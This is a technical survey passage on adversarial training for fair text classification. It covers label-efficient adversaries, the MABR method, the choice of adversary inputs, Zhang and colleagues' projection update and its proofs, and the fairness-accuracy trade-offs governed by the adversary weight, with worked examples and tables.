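Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Decoupling Adversarial Training for Fair NLP*, tested how far engineers can reduce the number of protected labels in text classification. Their objective has the same form as Beutel and colleagues', but they emphasise that the task head and the adversary can be trained on entirely different texts, and that the adversary's texts need no task labels. This makes data easier to find, but without task labels an engineer can't restrict the adversary to one class or balance the combinations of Y and Z.

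Their main experiment used Moji. They froze a pretrained network of 22.4 million parameters and trained three layers on top of it. The task head learned from all 100,000 tweets, while the adversary received dialect labels for 100%, 50%, 10% or 1% of them. For each percentage, they tried 30 values of λ between 0.01 and 100 and compared accuracy with the TPR gap.

The results for 100%, 50% and 10% were hard to tell apart, so 10,000 labels did about as well as 100,000. With 1%, the adversary still reduced the gap, but the classifier was less accurate at any given gap. A random 1% of this training set is 1,000 tweets, including only about 100 happy tweets in SAE and 100 sad tweets in AAE, the two combinations that go against the pattern in the data.

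Their second experiment was on detecting hate speech on Twitter. The protected attribute was whether the tweet's author was older or younger than the median age. The training set had about 31,000 tweets, and the adversary received age labels for as few as 0.1% of them. Even then, the trade-off between accuracy and the TPR gap was close to the one achieved with all the age labels.

That result is surprisingly good, because 0.1% of the training set is about 31 tweets, and an adversary with 256 hidden units seems unlikely to learn a general difference between age groups from so few. The adversary's gradient may have acted partly as noise that made the classifier rely less on any one feature, whatever the labels were. Training with randomly shuffled age labels would test this, but Han and colleagues do not report trying it.

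They also removed protected labels only from the training data. They chose λ by looking for the smallest TPR gap on a separate development set, and measuring that gap requires protected labels. The Moji development set has 8,000 tweets and the hate speech one about 6,700. The "1%" classifier therefore relied on about 9,000 dialect labels in total, and the "0.1%" classifier on more than 6,700 age labels. These experiments show that the adversary can learn from few protected labels, but not that an engineer can build and tune the whole system with so few.

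Han and colleagues removed labels at random. In practice, the people with known attributes are often those who chose to disclose them, and they may write differently from everyone else. Han and colleagues see the small number of labels as an ethical advantage, because engineers could use only characteristics that people have stated instead of inferring them. This is reasonable, but an adversary trained on people who disclosed their attributes may miss the signals that identify those who did not.

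They also tried debiasing the Moji classifier with an adversary trained on race labels from the hate speech data. Those labels divide authors into white and other, so they match Moji's dialect labels only loosely. The results were worse than with 1% of Moji's own labels, but much better than with randomly replacing some of the classifier's predictions, a crude method that narrows the gap but lowers accuracy. Some versions cut the gap by about half and stayed close to the original accuracy. Borrowed labels can therefore help when the datasets are similar, as with these two sets of English tweets.

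A test with less similar data gave much less convincing results. The task was part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on. The tagger learned from 13,500 sentences of web text, and the adversary learned author age from online reviews. Choosing reviews at random brought no clear improvement. Han and colleagues therefore trained simple classifiers to predict age from the tagger's representation and checked which reviews' ages the classifiers got right. Training the adversary on the reviews with the most predictable ages, the least predictable ages, or a mixture of both gave slightly better results. Without an adversary, tagging accuracy differed by 1.74 percentage points between the age groups. Among the fairest versions, the lowest median gap was 1.57 points. On a test set of 600 sentences, a reduction of 0.17 points is only weak evidence of an improvement.

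### Training without protected labels

*MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) uses no protected labels, such as race or gender, in training. Its adversary instead predicts whether an example looks as if the classifier handled it by a shortcut, such as relying on a dialect that happens to correlate with happy tweets in the training data.

The method adds two small networks, a bias detector and a discriminator, to every layer of the encoder. The discriminator is the adversary.

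1. Train the classifier normally for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data. At the same time, train each bias detector to predict from its layer's output whether the classifier will label the example correctly. The detector does not receive the task label.
2. Flag the examples for which a detector confidently predicts success. Yin and colleagues reason that if one layer's output is enough to predict success without knowing the task, the classifier probably used a simple feature.
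3. Flag the examples that the classifier gets wrong as well, because a shortcut often fails on people who do not fit the pattern.
4. Train the discriminators to distinguish flagged examples from the rest, and use gradient reversal to train the encoder against them.
5. Repeat the flagging and adversarial training on each new batch, because the classifier's behaviour changes as it learns.

Yin and colleagues set the detectors' threshold so that about 30% of examples fell outside it after the initial training. They did not weight the discriminators' losses, which is equivalent to setting λ = 1 at every layer. They continued training as long as accuracy stayed at or above 98% of its best value, a stopping rule that does not require measuring fairness.

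They tested the method with BERT and RoBERTa on dialect-labeled tweets from Blodgett and colleagues' collection and on Bias in Bios. They used the protected labels only to evaluate the results. The TPR gap here is the root mean square of the gaps for each class, which gives large gaps more weight.

| Encoder and task | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, MABR | TPR gap, ordinary training | TPR gap, MABR |
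|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, tweets | 77.1% | 76.6% | 0.243 | 0.137 |
| RoBERTa, tweets | 77.9% | 76.3% | 0.261 | 0.126 |
| BERT, biographies | 86.9% | 85.7% | 0.135 | 0.101 |
| RoBERTa, biographies | 86.3% | 85.2% | 0.132 | 0.109 |

These are averages over five runs. MABR roughly halved the gap on tweets and narrowed it by 17% to 25% on biographies, while accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. Using several layers mattered most on biographies. Without this feature, BERT's gap there was 0.128, close to the 0.135 of ordinary training. On tweets, removing it raised the gap only from 0.137 to 0.145.

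Yin and colleagues report that MABR often does better than methods that use protected labels. They compared it with two such methods, null-space projection and the related R-LACE, both of which delete directions from a representation. They did not include an ordinary adversary trained on protected labels, so their results can't show whether switching from that adversary to MABR reduces fairness, or by how much.

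It is also unclear why the method works, although there is better evidence that it narrows the TPR gap. Happy tweets in AAE fit the training pattern and are likely to be easy to classify, while sad tweets in AAE break the pattern and are likely to be misclassified. MABR flags both kinds, so the discriminator is not simply learning to recognise dialect. Yin and colleagues support their explanation with the finding that BERT's bias detectors were more than 79% accurate before adversarial training. But the classifier is about 77% accurate on test tweets, so a detector that always predicted a correct classification might score nearly as well.

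Other recent methods reduce the need for protected labels but don't eliminate it. Leteno, Perrot and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations*, train a network to predict the protected attribute on a different dataset that has labels. They then train the classifier so that its hidden representation is as independent as possible of the first network's. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, use people's self-descriptions in place of protected labels, but edit the finished representation and need no adversary. An engineer using any of these methods still needs protected labels for some test examples to check whether the gap has closed.

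### What European law allows

Since 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has allowed providers and deployers of AI systems to process special categories of personal data to detect and correct bias. The previous rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. These categories include ethnic origin but not gender or age, which fall under ordinary data protection law. Organisations may process the data only if doing so is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not achieve the same result. They must also restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. An engineer who wanted ethnicity labels for an entire training set would probably struggle to show strict necessity if a tenth of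 the labels would be enough.

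## What should the adversary be allowed to see?

An engineer has to choose the adversary's inputs as well as its examples, and both choices affect the definition of fairness it enforces. In Beutel and colleagues' design, the adversary receives the representation h. In other designs it instead receives the prediction Ŷ, which is the task head's probability because a hard yes-or-no decision gives no useful gradient. Either kind of adversary can also receive the true label Y.

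An encoder has fully defeated the adversary when even the best possible one gains nothing from reading h or Ŷ. What this requires depends on the design (⊥ means "is independent of"):

| The adversary reads | Defeating it requires | Result |
|---|---|---|
| h | h ⊥ Z | Demographic parity for any task head |
| Ŷ | Ŷ ⊥ Z | Demographic parity for this task head |
| h and Y | h ⊥ Z within each true class | Equalized odds for any task head |
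| Ŷ and Y | Ŷ ⊥ Z within each true class | Equalized odds for this task head |

Requiring h to be independent of Z is stricter than requiring only Ŷ to be, because anything computed from h is then also independent of Z. Showing the adversary Y as well changes the condition to independence within each class, which neither implies overall independence nor follows from it. If the groups have different base rates, h ⊥ Z rules out a perfect classifier. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) points out that the two groups' error rates must then add up to at least the difference in base rates. In the earlier worked example, where 50% of group A and 20% of group B are positive, at least one group would have an error rate of 15% or more. Independence within each class allows a perfect classifier, so the adversary that reads h alone is the most restrictive.

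In the same example, the classifier satisfies equalized odds but not demographic parity. An adversary that sees only the classifier's predictions identifies the group 59% of the time. An adversary that sees only the true label is right 65% of the time, because positives are more common in group A. Its accuracy stays at 65% when it also sees the prediction, so its higher accuracy comes from the label and does not indicate a problem with the classifier.

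In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of independence directly. Instead of an adversary, they used normalizing flows, networks that can reshape one group's distribution to match another's. On the Adult census data, making h nearly independent of the protected attribute cut the parity gap from 0.40 to 0.04 but raised the equalized odds gap from 0.28 to 0.40. Independence within each income class cut the odds gap to 0.08 and the parity gap to 0.17. On the Communities & Crime dataset, however, independence within each class raised the odds gap from 0.20 to 0.28.

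Parikh and colleagues also prove that independence within each class survives a change in base rates, provided the texts within each class stay the same. Overall independence generally does not survive such a change. This matters for a dataset like Moji, whose training set has an artificial link between dialect and sentiment that real tweets may lack. A drawback of the within-class condition is that if patients with a disease tend to be sicker in one group than in another, h cannot reflect that difference.

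### The representation or the prediction

Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, trained an adversary on the classifier's output alone. They wanted a classifier for particle physics whose output did not depend on uncertain experimental conditions. They noted that the adversary could take an intermediate representation as input instead, but considered this unnecessary. Madras and colleagues argue for giving the adversary the representation h because this makes it strictly more powerful.

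The disagreement is mostly about how the encoder will be used. A fair Ŷ is enough if engineers only use the encoder with its original task head. But they often train a new head on it, and a fair Ŷ from the old head doesn't guarantee that the new head's predictions will be fair. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) make this argument for controlling the representation in *Deep Fair Learning*. If h is independent of the protected attribute, any prediction computed only from h will be too.

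Madras and colleagues tested the difference on insurance and medical records. They trained encoders with a label that indicates a patient's risk of death, and treated being over 70 as the protected attribute. They then froze each encoder and trained new heads, with no fairness constraint, to predict ten other things, such as whether the patient had claimed for a particular condition. They measured unfairness as the difference in false positive rates plus the difference in false negative rates. Averaged over the ten tasks, unfairness was 0.244 for an encoder trained without any fairness constraint. Training against an adversary that read Ŷ and Y left it almost unchanged at 0.249, while training against one that read h and Y reduced it to 0.158. An attacker recovered the age group 78.7% of the time from each of the first two encoders and 76.1% of the time from the third; always guessing the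 larger group would be right about 74% of the time.

An adversary that reads only the prediction Ŷ can push the encoder to keep the protected attribute in its representation h, as a small simulation in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) suggests. The predictor received a person's group z, which was 0 or 1, and a measurement x that was on average one unit higher in group 1. Ordinary training gave roughly σ(0.7x + 0.7z), and training against an adversary that read only Ŷ gave σ(0.6x − 0.6z + 0.6). The negative weight on z cancels the group difference in x, so the prediction no longer depends on the group, but this correction requires z as an input. A text classifier does not receive z, so its encoder would have to infer it from the wording and keep it in h to make the same correction.

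### The projection term

Zhang and colleagues give the best-known version of the output-only design. Their adversary receives Ŷ for demographic parity, and both Ŷ and Y for equalized odds. For equal opportunity, they restrict its data to one class, as Beutel and colleagues did. The adversary's gradient passes back through the task head, so it changes both the head and the encoder.

They also changed the update rule. Let u be the gradient of the task loss L_Y with respect to the classifier's parameters, and let v be the gradient of the adversary's loss L_Z with respect to the same parameters. Plain gradient reversal moves the parameters against u − λv. Zhang and colleagues move them against

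u − proj_v(u) − λv, where proj_v(u) = (u·v / |v|²) v

The projection proj_v(u) is the part of u that lies along v. Subtracting it leaves the part of the task gradient at right angles to v, and a small step in that direction does not change the adversary's loss. The last term then raises that loss.

Without the projection, the task gradient can outweigh the reversed one, and the step then helps the adversary. Take a classifier with two parameters, u = (3, 4), v = (1, 0), λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. For small steps, the losses change by approximately these amounts:

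| Rule | Combined gradient | Change in task loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient reversal | (2, 4) | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| With projection | (−1, 4) | −0.13 | +0.01 |

Under gradient reversal, both losses fall, so the classifier becomes more accurate but also reveals more about the group. With the projection, the task loss falls by less and the adversary's loss rises. The last term is still necessary. Zhang and colleagues note that without it, training would never push the classifier to raise the adversary's loss, and the randomness of training batches would probably lead the classifier to lower it.

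Plain reversal with λ = 4 would give the same step. In general, the projection adds u·v/|v|² to the adversary weight, so the effective weight can change at every step. If the task gradient already hurts the adversary, u·v is negative, so the projection lowers the weight and discards a change that would have served both aims. The projection also needs enough parameters. In the earlier example where h was a single number, u and v lie on the same line, so the projection would remove the task gradient entirely.

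The rule has another consequence, which Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. Gradient reversal can settle at a compromise where u = λv. With the projection, the two remaining parts of the update are perpendicular and cannot cancel, so with exact gradients and a fixed learning rate, the classifier stops changing only where u and v are both zero. If greater fairness reduces accuracy, there may be no such point nearby. Training can then hover around a fair classifier, but it settles only if the steps get smaller.

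### What the proofs assume

Zhang and colleagues prove that a classifier satisfies demographic parity if it completely defeats the best possible adversary. The proof uses two entropies. H(Z) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss anyone can achieve knowing only how common each group is, or 0.693 for two equally common groups. H(Z|Ŷ) is the lowest average loss for someone who also knows the prediction.

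1. The best adversary outputs the true probability of each group given Ŷ, so its loss is H(Z|Ŷ).
2. Knowing Ŷ cannot make the best guess worse, so H(Z|Ŷ) is at most H(Z). The two are equal only if Ŷ and Z are independent.
3. If the classifier has completely defeated the adversary, the adversary's loss is H(Z).
4. Ŷ and Z are therefore independent, which is demographic parity.

For equalized odds, the adversary receives the true label Y as well as the prediction Ŷ. Its lowest possible loss in predicting the protected attribute Z is H(Z|Ŷ, Y), and the baseline is H(Z|Y), the lowest possible loss from the true label alone. The two are equal only if Ŷ and Z are independent within each true class.

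In the worked example, H(Z) is 0.693 and H(Z|Ŷ) is 0.676, so the classifier fails demographic parity. H(Z|Y) and H(Z|Ŷ, Y) are both 0.642, so it satisfies equalized odds. An engineer who compared the second adversary's loss with 0.693 would wrongly conclude that the classifier fails equalized odds.

This argument covers only the end point. A separate proof concerns whether training gets there. Let L(W, U) be the adversary's loss when the classifier has parameters W and the adversary has parameters U. Suppose W₀ makes the classifier give every text the same output, U₀ makes the adversary ignore Ŷ and do as well as it can without it, and training converges to W* and U*. Then

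L(W*, U₀) ≥ L(W*, U*) ≥ L(W₀, U*) ≥ L(W₀, U₀) = L(W*, U₀)

The first inequality holds because a trained adversary does at least as well as one that ignores Ŷ. The second holds because the classifier could otherwise raise the adversary's loss by moving toward a constant output. The third holds because no adversary has a lower loss than U₀ when the output is constant. The final equality holds because an adversary that ignores Ŷ has the same loss whatever the classifier does. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and the trained adversary does no better than one that ignores Ŷ.

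The first two steps require that L be convex in U and concave in W. Roughly, this means that neither network can get stuck at a point that is only locally best. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that neural networks do not satisfy this condition. The proof also assumes that training converges, which they say is hard to guarantee in theory or in practice. Louppe and colleagues had published a similar entropy argument two years earlier, and they also did not prove convergence for an adversary that takes a limited number of steps per round.

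The entropy argument, like Edwards and Storkey's bound, holds only for the best possible adversary. If a real adversary's loss is 0.693, the classifier may be fair, or the adversary may have failed to learn.

### Results on words and census records

Zhang and colleagues first tried the method on word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. Their model completed analogies such as "he is to she as doctor is to what?", while a linear adversary tried to predict the gender component of the correct answer from the model's answer. With the adversary, "nurse" remained the top completion, but "obstetrician", "pediatrician" and "dentist" replaced "nanny", "fiancée" and "maid". They show only this one list, which illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it.

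Their main test was predicting high income on Adult, with equalized odds between men and women as the goal. The predictor was a logistic regression, a model with no hidden layer, and its inputs included sex. The adversary was almost as simple. It could sharpen the predicted probability into something close to a yes-or-no decision, and it combined the result with the true label. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates of the two groups nearly matched:

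| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences were not statistically significant, but only 590 women in the test set had high incomes, so the significance test could have missed a gap of several percentage points in the false negative rate. The results also come from a single pair of models, not from repeated runs.

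The groups became more equal mainly because the classifier made more mistakes. After debiasing, it wrongly labelled 313 low-earning women as high earners, up from 120. It missed 222 more high-earning men and found only two more high-earning women (327, up from 325). The share of women labelled as high earners who really were fell from 73% to 51%. Whether this harms women depends on how the predictions are used. A lender that relied on them would offer credit to more women, but also to more women who could not repay.

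Zhang and colleagues compare these figures with results they attribute to Beutel and colleagues, and conclude that their own method equalizes both error rates better. The comparison is doubtful. In their own baseline, women have fewer false positives and more false negatives than men, but in the baseline they give for Beutel and colleagues, the pattern is reversed. This would make sense if the second set of figures treated low income as the positive class. Beutel and colleagues reported baseline gaps of 10.8 points among low earners and 5.9 among high earners. The gaps calculated from Zhang and colleagues' table are 11.8 points in false negatives and 6.8 in false positives, which fits the reversed definition fairly well and the usual one badly. The two methods also used different networks, so the comparison can't show whether an adversary should be given Ŷ or h.

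Training was difficult even with such small models. Zhang and colleagues report that their classifier often got stuck closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds until they raised the adversary weight during training. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness toolkit, now includes the method, and its *Adversarial Mitigation* guide gives a similar warning. The guide's first example aims for demographic parity on Adult with untuned settings. The resulting classifier gives the positive label to 97.9% of women and 48.5% of men, a gap of 49 points, compared with about 20 in the data. Tuning narrows the gap to 13 points.

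### An adversary for each class

The remaining design gives the adversary both h and Y. The simplest way is to append the label to h, but a weak adversary may then make poor use of the label. Suppose a high value of h₁ indicates African American English among happy tweets and Standard American English among sad ones. A linear adversary has to give h₁ the same weight in both classes, so it misses the pattern. An adversary with hidden layers can learn the pattern, but may not do so in practice.

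Zhao and colleagues avoid this by training a separate adversary for each class. On the Adult dataset, their method reduced the equalized odds gap more than Madras and colleagues' method, which uses a single adversary that sees the label. They credit both the separate adversaries and a different loss function, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

Han and colleagues, in their 2022 paper on equal opportunity, combine the two approaches. Their adversary first passes h through a shared projector, a small network that is the same for every text, and through another projector specific to the text's true class. It adds the two outputs and predicts Z from the sum:

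Ẑ = d(m_shared(h) + m_y(h))

Here m_y is the projector for class y, and d is the rest of the adversary. The shared projector can learn signs of group membership that appear in every class, while each class's own projector can learn signs specific to that class. Defeating the best possible adversary of this kind makes h independent of Z within each class.

Giving the adversary the sentiment label should matter particularly on Moji, because an adversary without it pushes the encoder to discard information about sentiment. An adversary with the label receives the sentiment directly, so it pushes the encoder to remove only the information about dialect that h adds to the label.

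Han and colleagues tested this on Moji and on Bias in Bios. For the biographies they combined gender with economic status, which earlier researchers had inferred from the person's country, to form four groups: wealthy women, other women, wealthy men and other men. Only 28% of the biographies had both labels, so the adversary trained on those while the task head used them all. The researchers allowed each method to lose up to 5% of accuracy on the development set and chose its fairest model within that limit. They define fairness as 100% minus the root-mean-square TPR gap. The test results, in percent, are averages over five runs with standard deviations:

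| Adversary | Moji accuracy | Moji fairness | Biographies accuracy | Biographies fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 61.2 ± 1.4 | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 55.5 ± 3.0 |
| Reads h only | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 92.9 ± 4.1 | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 62.0 ± 2.2 |
| Reads h only, larger network | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 92.0 ± 3.1 | 77.9 ± 2.9 | 62.1 ± 1.3 |
| Label appended to h | 67.9 ± 10.1 | 93.7 ± 3.9 | 77.6 ± 1.1 | 59.9 ± 2.7 |
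| Separate adversary per class | 68.3 ± 10.3 | 95.3 ± 3.3 | 77.6 ± 3.3 | 65.5 ± 4.6 |
| Shared and per-class projectors | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 95.2 ± 1.2 | 77.6 ± 2.4 | 63.7 ± 2.6 |

On Moji, the projectors have higher average accuracy and fairness than the ordinary adversary, but the ordinary adversary's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10.1 points, which suggests that one of its five runs collapsed. A classifier that gives every tweet the same label is 50% accurate and has no TPR gap. One such run and four at about 72.6% accuracy and 91.2% fairness would produce almost exactly the reported averages and spreads. If that is what happened, the projectors made training more reliable and were about four points fairer than the successful ordinary runs, but about two points less accurate.

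The evidence from the biographies is weaker. Fairness rose by 1.7 points, only slightly more than the standard error of the difference between two five-run averages. All the methods left large gaps between the four groups.

Extra parameters do not seem to explain the gains in fairness, since the larger ordinary adversary had more parameters than the one with projectors but gave less fair results on both datasets. Appending the label helped slightly on Moji and lowered fairness on the biographies. The value of the shared projector is less certain. Han and colleagues prefer their design to separate adversaries because it did about one point better on a combined measure of accuracy and fairness, averaged over both datasets and allowances of 5% and 10%. At the 5% allowance, however, separate adversaries gave fairer results on the biographies with equal accuracy.

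Han and colleagues also gave more weight to the rarer group within each class when they trained the adversary. Beutel and colleagues had found balanced groups very important on census data, but this reweighting lowered fairness from 95.2% to 90.4% on Moji and from 63.7% to 63.0% on the biographies. Han and colleagues suggest that the task head learns mainly from the larger group in each class, so an adversary trained on the same imbalance may already detect the information that matters.

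## What does the weight trade against what?

The adversary weight λ sets how much task performance the model loses for a given reduction in leakage. Stating this precisely requires mutual information, which is the amount by which seeing the representation h lowers the best possible guesser's average loss on a label. It is written I(Y;h) for the task label and I(Z;h) for the protected attribute. It is zero if h doesn't help the guesser, and it has the same units as cross-entropy loss.

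In the earlier worked example, seeing the classifier's prediction lowers the best guesser's loss from 0.693 to 0.676 for the group and from 0.647 to 0.471 for the true label. The prediction therefore carries 0.017 units of information about the group and 0.176 about the label.

### A price for leaked information

The encoder minimises L_Y − λL_Z. Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, worked out what this amounts to when the task head and the adversary are both as good as possible. In terms of mutual information, the argument goes as follows:

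1. The best task head's loss is H(Y) − I(Y;h), which is the loss without h minus what h contributes.
2. The best adversary's loss is H(Z) − I(Z;h), for the same reason.
3. Substituting both gives L_Y − λL_Z = H(Y) − λH(Z) − [I(Y;h) − λI(Z;h)].
4. H(Y) and H(Z) depend only on the data, so the encoder can change only the part in brackets. Minimising the loss means maximising I(Y;h) − λI(Z;h).

λ is therefore a price. One more unit of leakage improves the encoder's score only if it brings more than λ units of task information. In the worked example, an h that contains only the prediction scores 0.176 − 0.017λ, while an h that is the same for every text scores 0. Once λ exceeds about 10.5, the useless representation scores higher, even though the classifier satisfies equalized odds exactly.

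This happens because λ sets the penalty for information about the group rather than for unfair decisions. If the adversary also receives the true label, the penalty applies only to what h reveals about the group beyond that label. In this example h reveals nothing more, so no value of λ would penalise the classifier.

Xie and colleagues distinguish two situations. If the attribute has nothing to do with the task, the encoder can remove it without losing any task information, and the best solution is the same for every positive λ. They call this a "win-win equilibrium". If the attribute helps to predict the label, removing it makes the label harder to predict, so the best solution depends on λ.

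All this assumes the best possible adversary. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) suggests that adversarial methods err partly because real adversaries don't reach the lowest possible loss. With such an adversary, λ applies only to the leakage it detects. If it always detected a quarter of the true leakage, λ = 4 would have the same effect as λ = 1 with a perfect adversary.

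### Compromises that no weight selects

Suppose an engineer's network can produce only four encoders. The table gives each one's score, I(Y;h) − λI(Z;h), at five weights.

| Encoder | Task information | Leakage | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 | λ = 6 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.380 | 0.20 | −0.40 | −0.80 | −1.60 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.345 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
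| C | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.197 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Highest score | | | A | B | B | C | C |

A and B tie when 0.40 − 0.20λ = 0.35 − 0.05λ, which gives λ = 1/3. B and C tie at λ = 5. So A wins below 1/3, B wins between 1/3 and 5, and C wins above 5.

Encoder D does not have the highest score at any λ, because it scores higher than C only when λ is below about 3.3 and higher than B only when λ is above 7.5. Yet no other encoder is better than D on both leakage and task information, since A and B leak more and C has less task information. D would be the best choice for a company willing to accept leakage of up to 0.03, because it has twice the task information of C.

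On a graph with leakage on the horizontal axis and task information on the vertical axis, all points with the same score lie on a straight line with slope λ. As this line moves upward, the last encoder it touches has the highest score. D lies below the straight line from C to B, so no value of λ gives it the highest score. *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* (2020) describes the same problem for fairness and accuracy. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three decision policies, none of which beats another on both objectives. A weighted sum finds only two of them.

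The example also shows why results can jump. Raising λ from 1 to 4 changes nothing, but raising it from 4.9 to 5.1 cuts task information from 0.35 to 0.10, and trying more values in between would not find a compromise. Real networks can produce far more than four encoders, but a similar dent in the range of possible compromises would have the same effect. Beutel and colleagues found that more sensitive tuning of λ led to better trade-offs. Such tuning can locate B more reliably, but it can't find D. A collapse in accuracy between two neighbouring weights therefore doesn't prove that no compromise exists. It could also be a training failure of the kind described earlier.

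One alternative is Chebyshev scalarization, which *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front* recommends. It compares each encoder with an ideal and minimises the larger of the two weighted shortfalls. Let the ideal here be task information of 0.40 with no leakage, and multiply leakage by 5:

| Encoder | Task shortfall | Leakage × 5 | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
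| C | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Another option is to set a limit on unfairness instead of giving it a weight. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, point out that both kinds of method tie the model to a value chosen before training, so changing that value typically means training again.

In theory, choosing randomly between two encoders can fill the dent. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020) proves that this can achieve any average of their results. Suppose the system uses B for a random 60% of texts and C for the rest, and h records which one it used. Task information is then 0.25 and leakage 0.03, which is better than D. But varying λ would not reliably find this mixture either, because B, C and every mixture of them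 tie at exactly λ = 5, and at any other weight B or C does better than the mixture. Two people who submit identical texts may also get different decisions, which would be hard to justify to the one who loses out.

### Why weights from different papers are not comparable

Papers write the weight in different ways, and two of them use the same letter for opposite things.

| Source | Weight | Gradient the encoder follows | Ordinary training | Stronger debiasing |
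|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beutel and colleagues | λ | task gradient − λ × adversary's gradient | λ = 0 | Higher λ |
| Zhang and colleagues | α | task gradient − its projection − α × adversary's gradient | No value of α | Higher α |
| Xia and colleagues | α | α × task gradient + (1 − α) × gradient toward a 50% output | α = 1 | Lower α |

Setting α to 0 in Zhang and colleagues' rule does not restore ordinary training, because the projection still removes part of the task gradient. On the census data, they increased α during training by setting it to √t, where t is the training step, so the weight was 10 at step 100 and would reach 100 at step 10,000. To keep training from diverging, they reduced the classifier's step size in proportion to 1/t.

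In Xia and colleagues' setup, a larger α means less debiasing, and equal changes in α have very unequal effects. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the debiasing term's weight relative to the task loss from 1 to 19, and lowering it further to 0.01 raises the ratio to 99. They report that a value near zero hurt accuracy even on the training data, as expected when the task loss has almost no weight. A large value led to overfitting, perhaps because the classifier had already finished ordinary training before the adversary was introduced, so a large α mostly continued that training.

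Even when two papers use the same formula, the same λ can mean different things, depending on the number of labels and how the code computes the losses. Guessing with no information gives a loss of 0.693 on two equally common labels but 3.33 on 28 equally common professions, so the task loss may count for much more in the second case. If the code sums the adversary's loss over a batch of 32 texts but averages the task loss, the effective weight is 32 times the stated one. Within a single paper, Xie and colleagues needed a value of 1 for predictions from personal records, 2 for recognising faces and 8 for translation. A published weight is a reasonable starting point for repeating the same experiment, but comparing methods requires comparing the accuracy and fairness they reach.

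### When fairness has to cost accuracy

Zhao and Gordon (2019) prove in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least the difference in their base rates.

1. Each error changes the number of positives by one, so |p − r| ≤ e in each group.
2. Under demographic parity r is the same for both groups, so p_A − p_B = (p_A − r) + (r − p_B) ≤ e_A + e_B.

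The proof applies to any classifier, however it was trained. In the Adult test data that Zhang and colleagues used, 30.0% of men and 10.9% of women have high incomes. Under demographic parity, the error rates for men and women must therefore sum to at least 19.1 percentage points, so at least one of them must be 9.5% or more.

This bound weights both groups equally, while overall accuracy weights them by size. Starting from perfect predictions, an engineer could achieve parity by wrongly labelling 19.1% of the women as high earners, which would make 6.4% of all predictions wrong. Wrongly labelling 19.1% of the men as low earners would also achieve parity, but would make 12.7% wrong. Someone who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore prefer to put all the errors on the women, the smaller group.

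The bound doesn't predict how far accuracy will fall. Zhang and colleagues' classifier without an adversary had error rates of 17.4% for men and 7.1% for women. Their sum, 24.5 points, is already above the bound, so the bound alone does not imply that parity would make this classifier less accurate. Zhao and Gordon also show that the bound falls by one point for every point of parity gap that remains, so a gap of 5 points on Adult would lower it to 14.1.

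The same conflict can be expressed in the units that λ uses. Zhao, Dan and colleagues consider texts that contain enough information to determine both Y and Z. They prove that the most task information an encoder can keep without any leakage is

H(Y) − |p_A − p_B| × H(Z)

In the worked example, where 50 of group A's 100 texts and 20 of group B's are positive, the limit is 0.647 − 0.30 × 0.693, or about 0.44. An encoder could reach it by marking 20 texts from each group as positive, 50 as negative and 30 as unclear. The unclear texts are all positive in group A and all negative in group B, and the task head cannot tell them apart. Whether it labels them all positive or all negative, it makes 30 errors in one group and none in the other, a total that exactly matches Zhao and Gordon's floor.

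An encoder that keeps all 0.647 units of task information must leak at least 0.051 units of information about the group, because the true label itself contains that much. Removing that leakage also removes 0.208 units of task information. When λ is above about 4.1, the encoder with no leakage therefore scores higher than the one that allows perfect predictions.

The floor also depends on the population. It is 60 points in Moji's skewed training set, where 80% of tweets in one dialect and 20% in the other are happy, but it would be zero if the two dialects had the same share of happy tweets in actual use. An adversary that receives only h and trains on the skewed set may therefore force a sacrifice that isn't necessary for the real population.

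Equalized odds has no such floor, because a perfect classifier satisfies it whatever the base rates are. But few texts allow perfect predictions, and equalized odds can greatly reduce accuracy when one group's texts are harder to classify. Suppose positives and negatives are equally common, and the best possible classifier is 90% accurate for group A and 70% for group B. Group B's accuracy can't exceed 70%, so equal error rates require lowering group A's to 70%. If the groups are the same size, overall accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, with no improvement for group B.

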